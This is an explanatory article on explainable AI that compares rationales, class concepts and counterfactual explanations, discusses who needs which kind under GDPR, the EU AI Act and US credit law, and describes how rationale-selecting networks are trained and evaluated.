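# Explaining a neural network in three ways: rationales, class concepts and counterfactual changes to the input

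## What are rationales, class concepts and counterfactual changes?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods for understanding why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Much of the field deals with classifiers, programs that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Classifiers might label a film review "positive" or "negative", a photograph "zebra" or "fire engine", or a loan application "approve" or "reject". Many of the most accurate classifiers are neural networks, which return a class without a reason. Researchers have developed several ways to explain these predictions. A rationale is a part of the input that is enough to support the prediction. A class concept is a feature, meaningful to people, that the network associates with a whole class. A counterfactual change is a minimal edit to the input that changes the network's prediction.

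Such explanations are needed even when a model is highly accurate. *Deep Interpretable Modelling* (Babiker, 2023) describes a tool that researchers at Vanderbilt University built to find colon cancer cases in electronic patient records. It performed well at first, but the researchers then discovered that it relied on the fact that confirmed cases came from one particular hospital, not on medical clues in the records.

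### From an input to a predicted class

Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, write a classifier as a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. A photograph is already a list of pixel values. If the input is text, a program first replaces each word with numbers. The network passes the input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The results are called activations. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples.

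A toy classifier for film reviews is a simpler example. The word "great" adds 4 to a total, "moving" and "funny" add 2 each, "dull" subtracts 5, and every other word adds nothing. The output is "positive" if the total is at least 4 and "negative" otherwise. (If each class needs a score, the total can be the score for "positive" and a constant 3.5 the score for "negative". Totals are whole numbers, so the class with the higher score is always the output.) The review "A great story, moving and often funny" gets 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the output is "positive".

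Here the weights explain the prediction. Anyone who has the four numbers can work out the output for any review and see what each word contributed. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* that people often read the coefficients of logistic regression, a standard statistical model that also adds up weighted features, as the importance of each feature. A weight in a neural network can't be read this way, because it mostly connects one activation to another rather than a word to a class, and its effect on a prediction depends on everything that happens in the later layers. A network also has a great many weights. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe conveying the state of millions of interdependent variables to a layperson as extremely challenging.

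Kim and her co-authors describe the difficulty mathematically. They treat the model's state as a point in a space whose axes are pixel values and activations, whereas people think in a space whose axes are concepts such as "striped" or "curly". Interpreting a model means finding a map from its space to the human one, and the map can be useful without being perfect. On this view, a complete printout of the weights doesn't explain the model, because the weights haven't been translated into human concepts.

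### What in this input decided the prediction?

The standard definition of a rationale comes from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016). A rationale is a short selection of words from the input that, on its own, leads the model to nearly the same prediction as the full text. In the paper's example, if a model reads a beer review and predicts five stars for the beer's colour, the rationale should be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and should leave out the sentences about aroma. Without the requirement that the selection be short, the entire review would always qualify as a rationale.

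In the toy review, the shortest rationale is "great", which scores 4 by itself and so still yields "positive". "Moving" and "funny" also reach 4 together, and neither word reaches it alone, so the pair is a second minimal sufficient set. According to *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020), real predictions can also have several minimal sufficient subsets, but many methods return only one. A single rationale may therefore leave out other sets of words that would have been enough for the same prediction.

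The meaning of "on its own" also depends on how the rest of the input is treated. *What made you do this?* (2018) masks everything outside the selection and checks whether the score stays at or above a threshold, which is how "great" qualifies above. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) applies the same idea to photographs. It looks for minimal sets of pixels that suffice for the decision, and replaces each of the other pixels with the mean value over all images. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) uses a stricter definition. It holds the selected features fixed, draws the others at random from a distribution of inputs, and requires the predicted class to stay the same with at least some chosen probability. Under that definition "great" might not qualify, because the total falls to 3 or below whenever the random words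 include "dull". If one in ten of these randomly completed reviews contains "dull", then "great" preserves the prediction with probability 0.9.

Definitions also differ on which prediction a rationale must support. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) requires a rationale to be sufficient for a *correct* prediction, whereas Lei and colleagues require it to reproduce the model's own. This difference matters only when the model is wrong, but wrong predictions are often the ones that most need explaining, and only Lei and colleagues' definition works for them.

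Rationales of this sort are extractive, meaning the method copies them from the input. A free-text rationale justifies one prediction in newly written sentences, such as "the reviewer praises the story and was moved by it". Masking the remaining words is not enough to test such a sentence for sufficiency.

### What does the network associate with this class?

The question of class concepts is about a class in general, such as "positive" or "zebra", so it can't be answered from a single input. The usual example, from Kim and colleagues, is stripes for "zebra". The user supplies a set of striped pictures to define the concept, and the method measures the share of zebra pictures for which a small shift of the activations towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network that recognises doctors, where the questions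 are whether the "human" concept mattered and which concept mattered more. An importance value for each pixel cannot answer these questions. Yeh and colleagues see a mismatch in the level of abstraction, since pixel weights show which parts of one image mattered while people tend to reason by grouping similar examples.

Results on well-known image classes look sensible. *FastCAV* (2025), which tests a quicker way of computing the concepts, found that "red" was the most important colour for both "ladybug" and "fire engine", that "blue" influenced "police van", and that "striped" influenced "zebra". But associations are not guaranteed to be this harmless, and an investigator who ran the same test on the Vanderbilt tool might have found a hospital among the important concepts.

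The toy classifier's class concepts are the words "great", "moving" and "funny" for the positive class and "dull" for the negative class. They are the same for every input review, and they include "dull" even though the example review does not. In a realistic text classifier, a class concept would usually be broader than a word, such as the theme of praise for the acting.

### What would have to differ?

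Wachter and colleagues introduced counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, using a loan as an example. A bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The general form is that the output was p because certain variables had certain values, and it would have been p′ if those values had been different and all others had stayed the same. The ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible. Wachter and colleagues call this the "closest possible world" in which the outcome is different, a phrase from philosophy, and add that several such worlds may help a person more than the single closest one.

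The simplest way to edit a document is to delete words. *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (2016) adopts David Martens and Foster Provost's definition of an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the predicted class, while removing only some of them does not. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) applies this definition to images by removing segments instead of words, and calls a set with this property irreducible. For the toy review, a small table can list every possible deletion except that of all three words.

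| Words deleted | Total left | Output |
|---|---|---|
| great | 4 | positive |
| moving, or funny | 6 | positive |
| moving and funny | 4 | positive |
| great and moving | 2 | negative |
| great and funny | 2 | negative |

Deleting any single word doesn't change the prediction. The smallest deletions that do change it remove two words, for example "great" and "moving", or "great" and "funny". For a model that adds up the contributions of its words, the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a shortcut, which is to rank the words by coefficient times value and delete from the top until the class changes. This always finds a deletion of the smallest size.

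The size of the smallest change depends on which edits are allowed. If words may also be inserted, one is enough, because adding "dull" to the review lowers the total to 3. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) uses this wider notion in its instructions to a language model, defining the counterfactual of a customer review as another review, made from it with the fewest edits, that receives a different classification. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, uses a looser definition that counts any input that differs in a few meaningful respects, with everything else fixed, whether or not the output changes. An example is replacing "He is a nurse" with "She is a nurse". This definition suits an audit for bias, where an unchanged output is the desired result. But an edit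 that leaves a prediction unchanged does not explain it, so researchers report a flip rate, the share of proposed changes that alter the prediction. Someone who proposed deleting "great", then "moving and funny", then "great and moving" would have a flip rate of one in three.

When the input describes a person, a counterfactual change may also need to be one that the person could actually make to get a different decision. Such a change is called recourse, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) presents this kind of guidance as the goal of counterfactual explanations. For example, a higher income may qualify as recourse, but a lower age does not, even if the edit is small.

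### Local or global, post hoc or self-explaining

A local explanation covers one prediction, as "great" does for the example review. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a class or over all inputs, as the list of words for "positive" does. Rationales and counterfactual changes are normally local, and class concepts are normally global. Moving from one level to the other takes work. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat pictures where maps of important pixels highlight the ears more strongly in one than in the other. A viewer can't tell from either map how much ears matter for the class "cat", and would have to go through the pictures one at a time to find out.

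A post hoc explanation comes from a method applied to a model that has already been trained, as when Kim and colleagues test an existing image network for stripes without retraining it. A self-explaining model produces the explanation together with the prediction. In the system of Lei and colleagues, one component selects words and another predicts from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a model's inherent interpretability is a claim that needs the same tests as any post hoc method, even though the explanation is part of how the model works. A third kind, the self-explanation, is what a language model writes about its own prediction when a user asks, such as a list of the three most important words in a review. The model need not have been trained to do this.

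### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg are mainly concerned with the difference between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the output, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. If someone explained the toy prediction by the word "story", a reader might find this convincing, even though "story" adds nothing to the total. The danger is greater when the prediction informs a serious decision. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst kind.

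Explanations can also help people perform better without being faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, yet none of the highlighting would reflect how the model reached its output. For the same reason, it helps to distinguish faithfulness from simulatability, which is how well a person who has seen explanations can predict what the model will do.

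Two common tests of a rationale don't involve people. In Babiker's formulation, sufficiency is the model's score for the predicted class on the full text minus its score on the rationale alone, and comprehensiveness is its score on the full text minus its score on the text without the rationale. A good rationale has low sufficiency, despite the name, and high comprehensiveness. With the toy total as the score, "great" gets 8 − 4 = 4 on both. These values are a matter of degree, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be too, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which the two disagree.

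### "Why this class rather than that one?"

A contrastive explanation says why one outcome occurred rather than another. The actual outcome is called the fact and the alternative the foil, and the choice of foil can make an answer good or useless. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened the door because she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain that equally well. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) makes clear that the foil must be incompatible with the fact, so in a classifier that outputs one class, any other class can be the foil. Often it will be the class the person expected.

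Contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ, though many authors treat them as the same. Yeh and colleagues, for instance, put both under the question of what to alter in the input. A contrastive question compares the actual outcome with a hypothetical one, and the answer can be a difference between two classes, without any edited input. For example, to explain why Babiker's news classifier labelled a report about a takeover in the mobile-phone industry "sci/tech" and not "business", the method scores every word for each of the two classes and subtracts one score from the other. A counterfactual explanation would instead describe how the report must change for the same network to label it "business". *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction, in which a counterfactual concerns the events that would have led to the alternative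 outcome, or foil. With only two classes, the contrast adds nothing, as Babiker also found for film reviews, because explaining why the toy review is positive also explains why it is not negative.

### Real networks do not add

Arithmetic on four numbers gave all the toy answers because each word contributes the same amount regardless of the words around it. Jacovi and Goldberg list this independence among the assumptions behind many tests of explanations, without endorsing it. The phrase that mattered most in one of Babiker's negative reviews was "not really funny", but the toy classifier would still have added 2 for "funny". Yeh and colleagues construct the extreme case, a model whose output depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even, so someone who knows all but one of the features can only guess the output.

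Without additivity, there is no table of weights to read the explanations from, so each kind has to come from a search or from training. The beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used average about 145 words. A review of that length has more than 10^43 possible selections of words, far too many to try, so they trained a network to propose rationales. Finding a class concept requires example inputs and a way to locate the concept among the activations, unless the designers build concepts into the model. A program can look for a counterfactual change by proposing edits and rerunning the model on each, but the ranking shortcut no longer guarantees that it finds the smallest edit.

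## Who needs which kind of explanation, and why?

People usually want an explanation because they have a decision to make. A bank's engineer has to decide whether a loan model is ready for use, and a loan officer has to decide whether to follow its advice. A rejected applicant must choose whether to object or reapply, and a regulator must judge whether the bank has broken the law. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) divides the audience for explanations into four similar roles: developers, operators (professionals such as doctors or bankers who use a model's output), subjects (the patients or customers whom a decision affects) and validators (auditors, compliance officers and advocacy groups that check for fairness). The paper also suggests which methods suit each role, based on earlier research rather than a study of users.

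### Four decisions and the explanations they call for

A developer has to decide whether a model is fit for release or needs more work. The Vanderbilt team whose colon cancer tool relied on one hospital needed to know what the tool associated with cancer cases in general, which a class concept would show but a single patient's rationale would not. A developer could then confirm that the hospital mattered by changing it in a patient's record and seeing whether the prediction changed. Dhar and colleagues also recommend more technical methods for developers, such as circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the network's internal parts to help find the part that needs repair.

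An operator has to decide what to do about a model's output. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed someone who worked on a tool that warns supply-chain managers of delays. If the cause is the weather, the manager can do nothing, but a quick phone call may fix a smaller problem. The manager therefore needs a rationale, the part of the order's data that led to the warning. Even a faithful rationale only shows why the model expects a delay, so the manager still has to judge whether a call would help, which depends on the supplier.

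In the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment, a mobile phone company refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. Someone refused in this way has to decide whether to contest the decision or change something and apply again. A rationale would help her contest it by naming the data that counted against her, and a counterfactual change would help her reapply. Dun & Bradstreet gave her neither, but sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received even showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment used to refuse her.

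In the same case, an expert took on something like the auditor's role. To determine what Dun & Bradstreet must disclose, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the personal data behind each factor (such as date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. She also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, to check what the firm had told her. An auditor has to decide whether an explanation is true and whether the model treats people lawfully. One person's rationale settles neither question, so the auditor has to compare many people or test counterfactual changes, such as altering only the sex on an application. Dhar and colleagues list counterfactuals among the methods for validators, along with probing, in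 which an investigator trains a small classifier on a network's activations to find out what information they contain.

Four roles may be too few. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six: creators, operators, executors, decision-subjects, data-subjects and examiners. An operator gives the system its inputs and receives its outputs, while an executor makes the decision, and they can be different people. In CK's case, Dun & Bradstreet produced the assessment and the phone company refused the contract, so the phone company might not have been able to explain the assessment. A data-subject is someone whose personal data was used to train the system. They may never receive a decision from it and may just want to know whether it used their data, which no rationale, class concept or counterfactual change would tell them.

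### One person, several questions

Matching each role with one kind of explanation fails in practice. Dhar and colleagues themselves note that one person may hold several roles, as when a developer audits a model. Even someone with only one role asks different questions at different times. Designers told Liao and colleagues that users ask about the training data and the meaning of the output while getting to know a system, and ask "why?" when an output surprises them. One designer said that questions go from broad to very specific once users trust the system.

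A loan officer might need all three kinds of explanation at different times. In the first week, the officer might ask what the model associates with people who fail to repay, which a class concept answers. Later, the question might be why the model rejected a particular applicant, which a rationale answers. When meeting that applicant, the officer might need a counterfactual change to explain what would have had to be different for the model to approve the loan. If a bank gave its loan officers only rationales because a chart had assigned rationales to operators, they would have no answer for the applicant.

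Some users have little interest in the model's reasoning. A designer of a decision-support tool for doctors told Liao and colleagues that doctors dislike a system that only states how it arrived at a recommendation, because they already know how to choose a treatment. The designer got better results by imitating how a doctor looks for evidence. The tool presented a research paper that matched the patient, along with the paper's statements about whether the treatment was a good idea. This may be exactly the evidence a doctor needs about the treatment, but it is a faithful explanation of the model only if the model based its recommendation on that paper.

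### What people mean by "why?"

The theoretical case for fitting explanations to questions comes largely from Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, best known for concluding that people's questions are contrastive. Liao and colleagues also take from it that explanations between people are selective, giving one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number, and social, with the speaker adapting them to what the listener already believes.

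Because people are selective, a short rationale suits them better than a complete list of weights, but there may be several short rationales to choose from. In the toy film review from the previous section, "great" and the pair "moving" and "funny" were both minimal, faithful rationales. Someone who already knows that "great" counts for a lot would learn more from the pair. A program that always returns the same rationale cannot adjust for what the reader knows, as a human explainer would.

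Contrastive questions are harder to answer, because the program often has no information about what the user expected instead. In *Invisible Users*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023) asked 32 people without technical training about explanations and found that the alternative depends on what the person is trying to do. It may be the model's next most likely prediction, the prediction the person would have made, a more favourable outcome or a class that is easy to confuse with the predicted one. For a doctor who thinks a tumour is benign and sees the prediction "malignant", the alternative is "benign". With more than two classes, each alternative can lead to a different counterfactual change, and a single button marked "why?" doesn't let users specify which one they mean. Liao and colleagues therefore favour interactive explanations, in which users name the alternative and ask follow-up questions.

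Miller's review is mainly about how people explain things to each other. Users may well expect the same kind of explanation from software, but finding out what they ask for requires separate studies.

### The questions designers hear

Liao and colleagues worked out which questions each existing explanation method could answer and used them to build a question bank with nine categories. Three are about the training data, the output and the model's performance, and a fourth, "how", is about the model as a whole. The other five are about a single case: "why", "why not", "what if", "how to be that" (what would have to change for a different prediction) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the prediction).

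Rationales, class concepts and counterfactual changes fit fairly easily into this scheme. A class concept answers "how", a rationale answers "why", and a counterfactual change answers "how to be that". A rationale that preserves the prediction whatever the rest of the input contains also answers "how to still be this", because everything outside it can change.

The team then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. In 45 to 60 minutes, each interviewee listed questions that users would ask, went through cards showing the categories and, if there was time, ranked the cards by priority. The interviews produced 170 user questions, and the categories covered 124 of them. The researchers set aside another 22 that did not apply to AI products in general, such as a request for the summary of an article. The remaining 24 included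 questions about how the system changes over time, what a term means and what other people have experienced with the system.

"Why" and "why not" questions often ranked at the top. They came up for every product, typically after something unexpected happened. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked at the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Designers were reluctant to show accuracy figures, partly because lay users find them hard to interpret and partly because a model may do worse on real data than on test data. Counterfactual questions did not rank high either, and interviewees mentioned only three such questions from users.

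This is weak evidence that people do not want counterfactual changes. Few commercial products offered them at the time, and people seldom ask for something they have never seen. Several interviewees did see uses for them. One thought that supply-chain managers could try out different scenarios, and another thought that chatbot users could learn to phrase their requests better. The products also mostly supported analysis and professional decisions, so their users were more often operators than subjects. Rejected loan applicants might have asked many more questions about what would have to change. The interviewees were also all designers at one company, so the study has only second-hand evidence of what users want.

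To save time, the researchers put "why" and "why not" on one card, so its high rank does not show whether people wanted a reason, a contrast or both. The interviews suggest that the difference matters. One interviewee worked on a sales and inventory tool and had tried LIME, a widely used method that scores how much each feature contributed to one prediction. LIME would attribute a forecast of poor sales to the garment's boot cut, and she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference. She raised this while discussing "why", but only a counterfactual test could have answered her question.

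### The explanations lay people choose

Jin and colleagues asked lay people to choose between forms of explanation for imagined tasks, such as estimating the price of their house, checking their risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and preparing for a biology exam with a tool that recognises birds. For each task, the researchers named a goal, and participants selected and ranked cards that showed different forms of explanation. Participants could choose several cards for the same goal, and the study collected 248 sets of selections.

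No card showed a rationale as defined above. The closest was feature attribution, which scores how much each feature contributed to the prediction instead of selecting a part of the input that is sufficient for it. The closest card to a class concept was the typical example, a case that represents its whole class. A counterfactual example was a similar case with a different outcome. For five of the eleven goals, the table gives the share of selections that included each form.

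| Goal | Sets of selections | Feature attribution | Counterfactual example | Typical example | Model's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve one's own outcome | 22 | 50% | 82% | 27% | 18% |
| Tell similar cases apart | 14 | 36% | 71% | 21% | 0% |
| Understand an unexpected prediction | 46 | 61% | 28% | 41% | 43% |
| Detect bias | 20 | 60% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Decide how far to trust the model | 38 | 45% | 18% | 42% | 53% |

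The participants' choices varied a great deal with the goal, whereas a scheme based on technical knowledge would have given them all the same explanation, because they were all lay people. Their choices also conflict with part of Dhar and colleagues' scheme, which recommends feature attribution for developers and validators but not for operators or subjects. The participants chose feature attribution at least half the time for eight of the eleven goals.

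People do not always choose the explanation that would serve them best. Jin and colleagues report that participants tended to assume that features are independent of each other and cause the outcome, and that some used the ranking of features to decide what to change first for a better result. But changing the top-ranked feature can leave the outcome the same. In the toy film review, "great" is the most important word, yet the output stays positive if an editor deletes it. A rejected applicant who treats a rationale as a guide to recourse could make the same mistake, with more serious consequences. For recourse, participants wanted counterfactual examples that change only features they could control.

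The low figure for counterfactual examples under bias is surprising, since auditors can use counterfactual changes to test for discrimination. But participants seem to have understood bias differently. They wanted to know whether the training data included people like them and whether the model worked equally well for their group. Performance figures for each group are better evidence of that than any single case.

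Some forms of explanation also confused participants. Only seven clearly understood that a typical example represents a class, and many could not tell it from a similar case. Two did not understand the counterfactual example. The researchers recruited a small sample through posters and online notices in one metropolitan area in 2019, and some percentages are based on only 14 sets of selections. Participants also chose among cards rather than using a working system.

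In *Help Me Help the AI*, Sunnie Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, and showed them mock-ups of several types of explanation. The users cared more about information that would help them work with the app than about technical details. They wanted to know when to trust it, how to give it better photographs and how to get better at identifying birds themselves. They preferred explanations that pointed to parts of the bird, much as a human birdwatcher would. When they asked how to give the app better photographs, they were close to asking a counterfactual question, about what would have to differ in the input for the app to succeed, even though they had no unfavourable decision to overturn. Experiments are needed to find out whether people also do better with the explanations they prefer.

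### What European privacy law requires

Some people have a legal right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision that a machine makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In CK's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. Its main purpose is to let people express their view and contest the decision, so the company must intelligibly explain the procedure and principles it actually applied.

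Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. So the formula on the Vienna expert's list would not by itself satisfy CK's right, however useful an auditor might find it. A company also cannot justify giving less information by saying that its model is complicated.

The Court's judgment also permits counterfactual explanations but does not require them. For profiling like Dun & Bradstreet's, a national court could find it enough to tell the person to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. But the Court also states that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and one counterfactual change would not show her this. If CK learned only that a higher income would have got her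 the contract, she would not know whether her address or sex had also counted.

A rationale has a similar gap, because it may leave out data that the system used. CK would learn nothing about her own case from a general account that was the same for every customer. The safest way to comply is probably to combine a short account of the method, the data it used about her, and a few variations that would have changed the result.

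The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but if the real assessment produced a different result from the one reported to CK, the firm must explain how it reached the real one. If the firm considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show that part to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much CK may see. The authority may therefore see details that CK never does.

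### A second European right, and its uncertain start

The GDPR provision does not apply if a person makes the final decision. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system, and the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this includes decisions with a human in the loop. The article applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

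The affected person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. None of the three kinds of explanation describes the system's role, so a bank would also have to say, for instance, whether its loan officer could overrule the score. A rationale is a natural way to give the main elements, at least if the model's output was decisive. A counterfactual change alone would probably not be enough, because the article does not mention what would have led to a different decision.

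The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the central rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86 or move its date, so the right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. In practice, the right may have little effect before the end of 2027, because the postponed rules include the one that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. They also include Article 13, which requires the maker of a system to give the organisation using it the information needed to explain its decisions.

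The amended Act also has a transitional rule that exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the rule means a private bank could keep using its present credit-scoring model, unchanged, without ever having to answer a request under Article 86. The GDPR right would still apply to decisions the model makes on its own.

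### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less of an explanation but is more specific about its form. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and the lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant has lived at the address for too short a time.

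A rationale satisfies this rule if it identifies the factors that weighed most heavily in the refusal. The lender need not describe how its model works in general. A counterfactual change may not satisfy the rule, because it can involve a less important factor. Suppose an applicant lost most of the available points because of missed payments, lost a few more because of a low income, and fell just short of the required score. A small rise in income might be the smallest change that would secure the loan, but the lender must still list the missed payments in its notice. Reasons that satisfy the rule can still leave out what an applicant needs to know to reapply. Someone who reads "length of residence" knows one reason for the refusal but not how many more months at the same address would be enough.

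## How does a network show which part of an input decided its prediction?

Researchers obtain rationales in two main ways. They can build a network that selects some words and then predicts from those words alone, or they can take an ordinary trained network, score how much each word mattered, and keep the highest-scoring words. Both methods show the user a few highlighted words, but these support a stronger claim about what decided the prediction if the predicting network received no other words.

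### Selecting words, then predicting from them

Lei and colleagues divide the classifier into two networks, a generator and a predictor (which they call an encoder). The generator reads the full text and gives each word a probability of being kept. The program then randomly keeps or blanks out each word according to its probability. The predictor receives only the remaining words and outputs a class or, for beer reviews, a rating. Nobody marks the right words in the training data, so both networks learn from the correct ratings alone.

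Training minimises a cost with three parts. For a text x with correct answer y, let zₜ be 1 if the program selects word t and 0 if it does not. Then

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

where enc(z, x) is the prediction from the selected words. The squared term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term is a charge for each selected word, and the λ₂ term is a charge for each point where the selection starts or stops, which favours phrases over scattered words.

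Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ for the beer reviews. In the toy film review ("A great story, moving and often funny"), selecting only "moving" and "funny" would then add 2λ₁ + 3λ₂ = 8λ₁ to the cost, for two words and three breaks. Selecting the whole phrase "moving and often funny" would add 4λ₁ + λ₂ = 6λ₁, even though "and" and "often" contribute nothing to the toy total. A rationale may therefore include a word just because leaving it out would break up a phrase.

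Lei and colleagues checked the selections against about 1,000 beer reviews in which annotators had labelled each sentence by topic. When the generator selected 14% of the words to explain the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for a network with attention, a set of learned weights on the words, and 38.3% for a simpler statistical model. This test checks only the topic of the selected words, and a word can come from the right sentence without having affected the rating.

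### Why a yes-or-no choice is hard to train

A network normally learns from a gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each weight would affect the cost. But a tiny change in the generator's weights usually leaves every word's 0 or 1 unchanged, so the cost stays the same and the gradient is zero. The probability of each selection changes smoothly, so the average cost over all possible selections would have a useful gradient. But a beer review of typical length has far too many possible selections to add up.

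Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the average from samples. The generator affects the average cost only through p(z|x), the probability of drawing selection z for text x, and a short derivation gives

gradient of average cost = average of [cost(z, x, y) × gradient of log p(z|x)].

The average on the right is over selections drawn from the generator, so a few draws per review give an estimate of it. Each training step then makes selections with lower loss more likely relative to those with higher loss. This is a version of REINFORCE. Its estimates vary a lot between sets of draws, which can make training unstable.

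Many later systems use Gumbel-softmax instead. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) added it to the model of Lei and colleagues to make training faster and more stable. In Dai and Goebel's version (*Learn from A Rationalist*, 2026), the generator gives each word two scores, one for selecting it and one for leaving it out. The program adds random noise to both scores, divides them by a number called the temperature, and converts them into two shares that add up to 1. The predictor receives a 0 or 1, depending on which share is larger, but the gradient calculation uses the shares in place of that 0 or 1. A high temperature gives steady gradients, while a low one brings the shares closer to 0 and 1. Dai and Goebel lower it from 5 to 0.1 during training.

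*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* replaces the draw of 0 or 1 with a random variable that can be exactly zero and still has a usable gradient. The resulting model had lower prediction error than the one that draws 0 or 1.

Even with a good gradient, the two networks depend on each other. The generator can find useful words only if the predictor already responds to them, but the predictor can learn only from the words the generator selects. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem and find that it is worst for small networks. On film reviews with about 10% of the text selected, BERT Base, a medium-sized language network, had an accuracy of 91.2%, almost the same as its 91.4% on full reviews. The accuracy of the much smaller BERT Mini fell from 87.7% to 86.3%. On a set of small photographs in ten classes, with about 15% of each image selected,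 the smallest network's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 79.7%.

To fix this, they train the small network to imitate the selections and predictions of a larger one that has already learned to produce rationales. This raised BERT Mini to 89.2%, better than its result on full reviews, and the small image network to 93.6%.

### Scoring the words of a finished model

LIME and integrated gradients are two widely used post hoc methods. LIME runs the model many times on altered copies of the text, for example with random words missing, and fits a simple additive model to the outputs, whose coefficients are the scores. Integrated gradients moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up each word's gradient at each step. Both methods would recover the weights 4, 2 and 2 from the toy total because it is already additive.

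Someone still has to decide how many of the top-scoring words to keep. In one test, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) keeps as many words as human annotators marked on average in the same dataset. The cut-off therefore comes from outside the model, and the method doesn't guarantee that the remaining words are enough for the prediction. In the toy review, keeping one word gives "great", and keeping two gives "great" with either "moving" or "funny". Because "great" always ranks first, no cut-off gives "moving" and "funny" without it, although that pair is also a valid rationale.

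Dai and Goebel warn that LIME, integrated gradients and similar methods may identify features as important that did not matter to the prediction. In Lei and colleagues' design, the predictor receives only the selected words, whereas a model explained by LIME uses the full text. LIME's practical advantage is that a bank can apply it to the model it already has, without retraining or losing accuracy.

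### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. It also scores rationales on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two tests from the first section. Let m(x) be the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, in the class it predicts for the full text x. If r is the rationale and x∖r is the text without it, then

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

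comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

with all three confidences for the same class. A good rationale has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

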